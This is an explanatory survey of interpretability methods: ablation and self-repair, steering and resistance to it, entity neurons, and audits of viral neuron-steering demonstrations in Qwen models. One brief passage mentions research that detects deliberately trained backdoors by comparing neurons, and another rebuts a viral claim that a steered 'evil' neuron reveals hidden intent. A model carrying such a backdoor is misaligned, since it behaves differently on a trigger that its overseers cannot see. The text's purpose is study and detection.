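Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

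For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct one. It should have been at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers that rely on it. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that some researchers had suspected of causing this compensation.

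Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on general text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

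Part of this compensation is purely mechanical. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up everything that is left. If S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been repaired, although no other head or neuron has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as rough.

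Self-repair can also appear when removing a component stops a later one from opposing it. In an example from the same paper, an early component adds x to a logit, and a later component that reads its output subtracts 0.7x. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. This looks like 70% self-repair, although no other component has taken over the removed component's function.

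### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such standing opposition explains self-repair much more generally. They gave four models true and false versions of the same statements, and in each model found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. They moved the activations of these core neurons in steps from their normal values towards their values on the opposite statement. At each step they measured how much other neurons and directions downstream contributed to the verdict.

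A backup that switches on only when the main signal is lost should contribute nothing new at first and then rise. The contributions instead followed straight lines:

contribution = own + γ·λ

The dose λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when the core neurons have the values from the opposite statement. A direction with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, which opposes the core signal in the normal run and opposes it less as that signal weakens. Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model).

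This is good evidence against a hidden switch in these particular directions. But Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the high share of counterweights may be specific to that choice. Most of the evidence also comes from one true-or-false task. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they audited. This doesn't refute the older figure of 30%, because the earlier study measured the direct effect of attention heads on the next token, while Ahmad and colleagues measured the contributions of selected directions to a verdict.

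Takeover and release can also occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. As more heads were removed, the net response of the backup heads grew. Meanwhile, the suppression from heads that suppress copying weakened and had almost vanished by the tenth removal.

The exact mechanism matters less to someone who only wants to find the parts that single ablations miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-studied example from GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". On such prompts, the right name leads by 2.57 logits. Ablating the three main heads that write the name changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensate. Ablating the main heads and the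 backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that, in an intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant part. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. The figure was only 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to the amount of damage.

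### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Researchers can set a feature to zero, set it to its average, or replace it with its value on another text (resampled ablation). Ahmad and colleagues show that all three are doses on the same scale, though the experimenter usually doesn't know how large each dose is.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 4, so the dose is λ = (activation − 4) / 2. Suppose also that the neuron's average activation is 3 over the dataset, that its activation is 5 on some unrelated text, and that a counterweight contributes −λ.

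| Intervention | New activation | Dose λ | Counterweight's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Resampled ablation | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean ablation | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | 2 |

With resampled ablation, the counterweight appears to oppose the verdict slightly less strongly, but with zero ablation it looks like a strong backup. Zero ablation moves the neuron twice as far from the midpoint as a false statement would, so it does more than remove the signal for "true". The last entry is probably also too high, because the response is linear only for doses between −1 and 1 and levels off beyond full reversal.

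Zero ablation also tends to disturb normalisation most. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens on which one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects. Normalisation amplified the remaining logits on all of these tokens after zero ablation, on 99% after mean ablation and on 91% after resampling. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation factors fixed.

Mean ablation keeps what the texts have in common, which is useful for studying what distinguishes them. But the average may be a value that no text produces. Suppose a feature is at 0 on nine texts out of ten and at 10 on the tenth. Its average is 1, so mean ablation turns it on slightly in the nine texts where it was off. Resampling always uses a value from a real text, but the result depends on which text the researcher draws. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts for this reason, and still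 saw large differences in the results from one prompt to another.

### Resistance to steering

Models can counteract what a researcher adds as well as what a researcher removes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in ordinary runs of five of the seven model families they examined. The average cosine similarity between consecutive layers' contributions to the stream was about −0.2. As they gradually doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer's opposition to it grew roughly linearly. When they removed the contribution, some of the next layers added a similar one.

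The next layer almost completely reverses some directions in a layer's output, while others become stronger. The correction begins to weaken once a contribution is more than doubled, so Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering may need such large doses to exceed what the next layer can correct. They did not test this on steering. This cancellation is absent from GPT-2, which does repair itself after ablation, so it can't account for all self-repair.

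A much more visible kind of resistance appears in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers asked five models to explain practical and academic subjects while adding the direction of an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. They set the steering strength for each feature so that the models' first attempts at an answer averaged about 30 out of 100, as scored by a judge model. Without steering, answers scored about 90.

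In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probabilities while a feature for body positions was turned up. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The judge gave the first attempt 0 points and the second 75. The second attempt still showed the feature's influence and included a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, started again in at most 1.2% of replies and improved in fewer than 1%. No model started again in any of 7,892 replies without steering. The largest model resisted most, but it was the only one of its size, so the results can't separate the effect of size from differences in training or design.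 The judge counted only explicit restarts, so a model that drifted back to the subject without one would have scored zero.

The resistance also depended on the dose. In a separate sweep, successful restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated dose. Weaker doses left little to correct, and stronger ones reduced the text to repetition before the model could recover.

### What the restarts depend on

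McKenzie and colleagues looked for features behind the restarts by comparing answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. They picked 26 SAE features whose activations differed. Setting all 26 to zero lowered the share of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features with similar activity gave 4.2%, which is within the margin of error of the original rate. On 20 new prompts from other subjects, ablating the chosen features reduced successful restarts by 30% to 45%.

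These controls are fairly convincing evidence that the features contribute. But in the main experiment, removing them cut successful restarts by only about a quarter, so most restarts do not need them. Other features may do the same job, as with the lamp, or most of the mechanism may lie elsewhere.

The researchers had called these features off-topic detectors, but about half were more active when the text was on topic, and ablating either half reduced restarts by a similar amount, so they now use the more cautious name "self-correction-associated" features.

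Reading off-topic text is evidently enough to make the model restart, even if it doesn't detect the steering itself. McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginning of steered, off-topic replies into a new run without steering and let the model continue. It tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these attempts succeeded. On the same prompts, the steered model tried in only 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded about half the time, so steering evidently mostly hinders correction.

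It is less clear what keeps the model on topic after a correction, while steering continues. On a separate relevance scale, replies that began under steering scored 8.7. When the researchers first supplied on-topic text as long as the correction, the steered continuation scored 30.4. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. On-topic context therefore explains about half of the improvement. The other half might come from an internal mechanism, or from corrective wording that helps more than ordinary on-topic text. But the researchers took these corrections from episodes in which the model had recovered, which probably favours the model's own text.

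### A neuron for Obama

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), Yona, Barzilay and colleagues looked for a neuron for each of 200 well-known people, places, works and organisations. The neuron had to activate strongly and consistently at the end of the name, whatever the prompt asked about. They ranked neurons by the square of the average activation divided by its spread across prompts, after adjusting for each neuron's usual activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the names. The neuron for Barack Obama also ranked first for most misspellings and variants of his name.

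To suppress knowledge of Obama, Yona and colleagues multiplied this neuron's activation by numbers from 1 down to −3. At −3, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.12, where 1 is normal recall, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind.

The researchers describe this as evidence that the neuron is necessary, but multiplying its activation by −3 does more than remove the neuron's effect. A normal activation of 5 becomes −15, so the neuron subtracts three times as much as it usually adds. As with the Qwen features and the soup recipe, setting the activation to zero would test necessity more directly.

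They also tried to restore the model's knowledge of an entity without giving its name. They wrote questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", set the activations at "X" to the average for all 200 entities, and then turned on the neuron for one of them. They tested this on 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name. The first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five choices for 63.3% of these questions, compared with 1.8% without turning on the neuron and 1.8% with a neuron for a different entity.

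The wrong-neuron control shows that activating just any such neuron does not produce the answer. However, the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the neuron's usual distance from its average, and kept the best one. They acknowledge that this may make the result optimistic. Some entities also share a neuron, such as Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, or Japan and the Empire of Japan.

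The results were nearly as good in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, where 123 neurons passed the suppression test and 190 of the 200 names had the same top neuron. The causal evidence was weaker in the other five models. The table gives the figures for the original model and for four from other families.

| Model | Neurons that pass the suppression test (of 200) | Of these, entities that activation restores |
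|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Suppressing a neuron in OLMo also affected the control entity, which weakens OLMo's apparently strong result in the last column. A failed test does not show that a model lacks such neurons, since the model's knowledge of an entity may be spread over several. The table shows that a clean result in Qwen2.5-7B is a poor basis for general claims about language models.

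### One weight that breaks everything

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a removal with a far larger effect. Setting one parameter in Llama-7B to zero destroyed the model's ability to write meaningful text and reduced its accuracy on standard tasks to about the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did comparatively little harm. The critical parameter is one number in the value weight of an early neuron, and it produces an extremely large activation that persists through the later layers. Without this parameter, the model gives far too much probability to very common words.

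Removing this weight breaks French, arithmetic and knowledge of Obama, so by the ordinary test it is necessary for all three. That doesn't make it a French feature. A lamp also fails without its fuse, but the fuse doesn't control when the lamp turns on. To attribute a specific function to a part, a researcher must also show that other behaviours survive its removal. This is why the stable score for Trump matters as much as the lower score for Obama.

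This also applies to switch-like features. If ablating a feature stops the model from answering in French but makes it produce gibberish, the ablation has damaged the model as a whole. The result would suggest that the feature helps choose the language only if the model still answered fluently in another language.

### Interventions that open a dormant path

An intervention can also produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen with patching. The patched direction can have two parts, one that tracks the feature but has no effect on the output, and another that could affect the output but normally does not vary with the feature. The paper calls the apparent success an interpretability illusion.

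In a made-up example, two numbers are part of the model's stream. The first is −1 when the model is about to answer in English and 1 when it is about to answer in French, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in both cases, though raising it would make later layers produce French. Other parts of the stream carry the model's actual choice of language. A researcher searching for a direction that controls the language may find v = (0.71, 0.71).

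| | Activation | Reading along v |
|---|---|---|
| English run | (−1, 0) | −0.71 |
| French run | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| English run after patching along v | (0, 1) | 0.71 |

Patching along v adds (1, 1) to the English run, which raises the second number to 1, and the model answers in French. Patching either number alone would have no effect, because the model doesn't use the first and the second is 0 in both runs. The direction can be used to read and steer the model correctly, but its effect depends entirely on a path that was dormant in both original runs.

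The reading after the patch is also normal, since it is the same as in the French run. But the combination (0, 1) never occurs in ordinary text. Keeping a feature's value within its natural range is therefore not enough to rule out an illusion.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues dispute how much this shows. They argue that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad because it can include even intuitive and desirable explanations. They also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their directions.

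The reply is right that a feature the model uses may well lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, because nothing in training forces it to avoid them. An ignored part does not prove an illusion. But however often illusions occur, the example shows that a successful patch alone can't establish the normal mechanism. The researcher can check whether the part that later layers read also varies between ordinary English and French runs. If it does not, the patch has probably activated a dormant path.

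Steering and ablation both risk putting a model into internal states that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda point out that in ablation, the model has had no training in responding sensibly to such states.

### What a claim about one feature needs

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a feature makes a model answer in French. Turning the feature up in English conversations tests whether it is sufficient to produce French answers there. Turning it down in conversations where the model would have answered in French anyway tests whether it is necessary. If the feature passes only the first test, it may be one of several causes, or turning it up may have activated a pathway the model doesn't normally use. A feature that passes only the second may be something the model needs in order to answer in French, but not what triggers the switch.

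The doses should stay within the range the feature takes in ordinary text, at similar positions in a reply. If French appears only at ten times that range, the experiment shows that the researcher can use this direction to produce French. That is useful for control, but it is weak evidence of how the model itself produces French. Testing several doses within the range also lets researchers compare experiments that used different kinds of ablation.

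If turning the feature down has no effect, the researcher should look for a backup before calling it irrelevant. The three Qwen features corrupted recipes mainly when pushed down together, which suggests that a feature can matter even if turning it down alone does little. Testing every pair among 1,000 features would take 499,500 experiments, but testing only the pairs that include the feature in question takes 999. The features whose effects grow most when that feature is ablated are the best candidates for a joint ablation. This search can miss groups of three or more features that back each other up, so a negative result remains provisional.

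Finally, the researcher has to choose the feature and the dose on one set of prompts and test them on another. Otherwise the search can produce an apparent effect by chance. If a useless push succeeds 2% of the time at any one dose, at least one of nine independent attempts will succeed about 17% of the time. Random controls therefore need the same nine attempts, or the researcher has to fix the dose before looking at the test prompts.

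## Sweeps of every neuron, viral demonstrations and their replications

In autumn 2026, steering single neurons became a popular hobby. Open models such as Alibaba's Qwen can run on one graphics card, and a reply in a strange voice is easy to share. If nine attempts can make an ineffective intervention look successful, searching a whole model can produce many false successes.

### Every neuron in Qwen3-8B

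In Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, Joshua Fonseca Rivera pushed each of the model's 442,368 neurons alone, first up and then down, and asked "Who are you?" each time. Without a push, the model answers that it is Qwen, a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it wrote "I am a smallpox virus" when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

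Like Liu, Fonseca Rivera set the size of the pushes relative to the residual stream's typical length, starting at 1.25 times that length. If the reply was incoherent, the software retried at 1.0, 0.75 and then 0.5, and kept the first coherent reply. A judge model, Claude Haiku 5.5, compared each reply with the normal answer, categorized it and named any persona it found.

By Liu's formula, these pushes give alignments between 0.45 and 0.78, so even the weakest is stronger than the 0.3 to 0.4 at which the language and arithmetic neurons took effect. The total of 1,891,603 replies includes about a million retries. Each push allowed at most three retries, so at least 38% of the pushes must have produced incoherent text at full strength.

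The library keeps one reply per neuron and direction, so it can't show whether the change was gradual or abrupt. The exchange with Claude about its physical form has the same limitation. The library also doesn't record effects at lower doses. For the tennis feature described earlier, this procedure would have recorded tennis but not soccer.

The 3.9% is a share of pushes. Some neurons may produce a persona when pushed in either direction, so between 3.9% and 7.7% of neurons produce one in at least one direction. Another 35,074 replies were off topic, about as many as claimed another identity.

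Some replies depend on small rounding differences. A graphics card processes several prompts together in a batch, and the rounding varies slightly with the batch. This can change which token greedy decoding picks when two are almost equally likely. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when only the batch changed. Clear personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reproduced in reruns with three batch layouts. At that rate, about 2,600 of the 34,220 would fail to reproduce, and the true number is probably higher because less clear personas are presumably less stable. No human has checked the judge's labels.

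### From a topic to an identity

The question itself may explain many of the personas. Once the model has written "I am a", the next words have to name something. A push towards words about infectious disease might add a hygiene warning to a recipe, but after "I am a" it could make the model call itself a virus.

Steering may bring out other personas by weakening the model's usual answer. In Anthropic's *assistant axis*, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B invented other identities when researchers steered them away from their Assistant persona. At very high strengths, the models sometimes wrote mystical, poetic prose regardless of the prompt. A neuron that disturbs the Assistant persona could therefore produce a new identity without representing it, just as suppressing Claude's refusal about Michael Batkin led to an answer about chess.

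Testing other prompts would help distinguish these explanations. A neuron for diseases should also make the model mention diseases in answers about cooking or travel, whereas one that only weakens the Assistant persona should not. The library used a single prompt, which Fonseca Rivera lists as a limitation.

Fonseca Rivera applied the same recipe to other models, including Talkie, which was trained only on text written before 1931 and normally answers as a person of that period. Breen's *Who does Talkie say it is?* presents a separate library for Talkie, with replies from an Egyptian sin-cleanser and a water-hen. Breen warns that the number of personas doesn't measure the effect of a push, because Talkie often claims to be a historical person without one.

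Breen began with 400 random neurons, ten from each of Talkie's 40 layers, and pushed each one in both directions, which produced 800 replies. That is enough to estimate an overall rate. If the true rate of some result were 4%, the estimate would usually be within about 1.4 percentage points. But each layer contributes only 20 replies, so at a 4% rate, a layer would average fewer than one reply showing the result. Comparing layers takes something closer to a full sweep, and the Qwen library charts the share of personas in each layer.

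Such a chart is easy to overinterpret. A push at an early layer passes through more of the network, which can amplify or correct it. The recorded doses may also differ between layers because of the retries. Strong pushes at a layer with many personas often disturb the model's account of itself, but the model may normally produce that account elsewhere.

### A chatbot that "turned evil"

In early November 2026, one of these experiments reached the news. The X user @chiefofautism claimed to have raised the activation of one neuron in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, after which the model wrote about wanting to hurt people and described them being tortured and killed. According to the Vietnamese outlet VTC News, a smaller increase also produced violent text. CafeF's reprint is headlined *Chatbot AI trở nên độc ác* (roughly, "AI chatbot turns evil"), but the article notes that nobody had independently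 confirmed the result and that the experiment does not prove that the chatbot has feelings, consciousness or a real desire to harm anyone.

One X user asked how anyone could know that this wasn't an honesty neuron, suggesting that the push had revealed an intention the model normally hides.

The violent text is not evidence for this. Language models learn from human writing, which includes violent fiction and threats, and pushing a neuron can make similar text more likely. Once the model has written one violent sentence, that sentence also makes further violence more likely. The same kind of intervention produced the smallpox reply, which is not evidence that Qwen3-8B is a virus. Pushing a different neuron can make a model write affectionately, which is equally poor evidence of hidden love.

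Evidence of a hidden intention would have to come from how the model works when nobody is intervening on it. It would be more worrying if the neuron were active while the model planned an ordinary task and switching it off changed the plan. Researchers can also look for what further training added to a model. Shone and Dunlap did this with models deliberately trained to have flaws such as backdoors, which are behaviours that only a specific trigger sets off. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model to find the neurons behind the trained behaviour.

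### One example out of 900,000

Even if the violent text is genuine and repeatable, its significance depends partly on how many neurons the user tried, and the news reports don't give that number. If one push in 10,000 made a model write something equally disturbing, a sweep the size of the Qwen library would produce about 88 such replies. At one in 100,000, it would still produce about nine.

The relevant chance rate depends on the claim. In Qwen3-8B, ten random pushes have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one non-AI identity, so a persona alone is unremarkable. It would be more impressive if pushing one neuron produced the same persona on many prompts while equally strong pushes on hundreds of random neurons never did. A matched random control therefore also estimates how often the result occurs by chance.

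A commenter on *do we need sparsity afterall* raised a similar objection to the post's search for influential neurons in Gemma. The commenter argued that even if neurons were random, ranking them by estimated effect would still turn up a small set with large effects.

Breen discloses this kind of selection. After the random sample, Breen searched the more promising layers. Breen notes that these later samples can't be used to estimate population rates. A further search covered 5,984 pushes on single neurons and 1,668 trials with pairs of neurons. From these, an AI system picked 42 "discoveries" for being surprising, specific and readable. Breen treats a surprising reply as a lead for follow-up and does not claim that it reveals a stable identity.

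Choosing the prompts adds another round of selection. Benson's *These neurons control territorial claims* maps how pushing any of 14 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B changes which country the model names as the owner of various regions. Its "revealing prompts" are "chosen to make the neuron's influence visible". That is reasonable for illustrating an effect, but if the model only slightly favors one country over another for a disputed territory, many unrelated pushes could change its answer. To justify the word "control", Benson would need to show that these neurons have more effect than random ones on prompts chosen in advance.

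### Recipes and audits

By late October, people were also publishing recipes, each giving a neuron, a dose and a name for the resulting behaviour. The website Neuronary collects these recipes. Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability data, lists a collection of feed-forward neurons alongside its SAE dictionaries.

Others soon tested the recipes. N. Watson published *Persona neurons, pushed hard* on 25 October and *What steering demos measure* a day later, when M. Bowling also published *I audited the viral Qwen neuron zoo*. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, cite these audits as evidence that many published recipes are fragile or nonspecific. The effects varied with the dose, the context of the evaluation, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. This rounds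 the numbers, so it can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied, as a different batch can.

Chawla and Dhiman tried four of Neuronary's recipes on Qwen3.5-4B to create a chat character they called a "distant crush", who is guarded but sometimes warm.

| Recipe | Effect on the character's replies |
|---|---|
| Partner | Inserted words such as "partner" |
| Sleepy | Brought up sleep |
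| Second Guesser | Echoed the prompt or left the role |
| Secret obsession | Became repetitive and incoherent |

None of the recipes produced the intended stance at the tested dose. This is only partly a failed replication, because the recipes had other purposes. The Partner and Sleepy recipes did affect the topics their names suggest. This fits the idea that many persona neurons mainly favour certain words, which become an identity only when the model is asked for one. The other two recipes look more like real failures, although a different dose might have worked better.

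### A neuron for keeping one's distance

Chawla and Dhiman then searched for a neuron themselves. They wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages. For example, the character answers "Can we meet again soon?" with either "Maybe next week" or "Yes, please!" They ran both versions through the model and gave each neuron a score:

q = (‖v‖ / m) × average of (activation on the guarded reply − activation on the eager reply)

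Here v is the neuron's value weight and m is the typical length of the residual stream. If v has length 2, m is 20, and the activation averages 1.5 higher on guarded replies, then q is 0.15, meaning the neuron's contribution differs between the two kinds of reply by 15% of the stream's length. A steering dose of 0.3 would be twice that difference. Chawla and Dhiman do not report q for the neuron they chose, so it is unclear how far they pushed it beyond its normal range.

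Eight pairs are very few for a model with 294,912 neurons. If the sign of every difference were random, about 2,300 neurons would differ in the same direction in all eight pairs. The choice of examples also matters. When the researchers first compared guarded replies with ones in the usual assistant style, they found neurons that had little effect or made the character sound like a help desk. They found neuron 7515 in layer 9 only after writing both kinds of reply in the character's voice. They then tested this candidate on new messages.

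The main test used nine messages, with three sampled replies to each. Three language models, A, B and C, rated how distant each reply was on a scale from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back), without knowing which replies were generated with steering.

| Push | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Three random neurons in the same layer, +0.3 | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
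| Neuron 7515, +0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
| Neuron 7515, +0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |

All three raters scored the character's distance well above the random-neuron level when neuron 7515 was used, but the random neurons also made the character more distant. At the same dose, the most effective random neuron produced 38% to 48% of the rise from neuron 7515, depending on the rater. Without random controls, that part of the effect would have seemed specific to neuron 7515.

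Three controls are also too few to show how unusual the neuron is, since an ordinary neuron would come first out of four a quarter of the time. The wide gap makes luck a less likely explanation. But to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the layer's neurons perform as well, the researchers would have to test about 300 random ones and find none that matched it.

The effect looks gradual rather than switch-like. In a separate test with 12 replies at each dose, distance generally rose and warmth fell between 0 and +0.4, with some reversals. At +0.5 the replies became vaguer rather than colder. The useful range ended at about the weakest push that the Neuron Persona Library tries, though the two scales are not exactly comparable. A sweep that used only the prompt "Who are you?" would probably have missed this neuron.

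The effect depended on the character prompt, which told the model that it was Sam, a 27-year-old human texting a friend. On six ordinary assistant tasks without this prompt, a push of +0.3 lowered the warmth rating only from 3.28 to 3.06 out of 5 and hardly affected how well the model completed the tasks. As Sam, the steered model sometimes avoided the question, replying "Who cares about math" when asked for 9 times 6. At +0.3 it gave the correct answer in only one of three trials, compared with all three for the unsteered model.

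Chawla and Dhiman also reversed the push between messages to make Sam alternately cool and warm. Across 24 planned mood changes, the replies moved in the intended direction 18 to 21 times, depending on the rater, compared with 7 to 9 times when they pushed a random neuron. However, the replies meant to be warm were about as close as unsteered ones, which already scored around 1.6 for distance, so in these conversations the researchers were mostly turning distance on and off.

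The human evidence is more limited. Only one reviewer is recorded, who blindly compared replies steered with neuron 7515 against matched controls. When the reviewer noticed a difference, the steered reply was the more distant one, but many pairs seemed about the same. The study did not compare steering with asking the model to be distant, even though prompting worked better than steering in AxBench.

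### Pushed and unpushed neurons

The search for neuron 7515 at least began with how the model's neurons respond to text. A sweep skips this step and pushes every neuron, even those that would never be active in the given context. It can establish how often a push of a given size changes the answer to a question, and in which layers, but not what a neuron contributes without a push.

A sweep can also push a neuron in a direction it does not normally take. Shone and Dunlap found that the "John" neuron described earlier adds that name only when its activation is negative, so turning it up would have the opposite effect. A sweep tests both directions, but its results do not show which of them, if either, the model uses.

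Such a push can be useful for control, but it supports a different kind of claim from an audit like Cammarata's, which examines what a neuron does as the model processes text. A direct test of neuron 7515 would be to write a prompt that makes Sam distant on its own, record the neuron's activation, and then set it to zero. If Sam stayed just as distant, the model would have some other way of producing the stance, possibly including a backup. Pushing the neuron would still change the stance, but the model wouldn't need the neuron to produce it.
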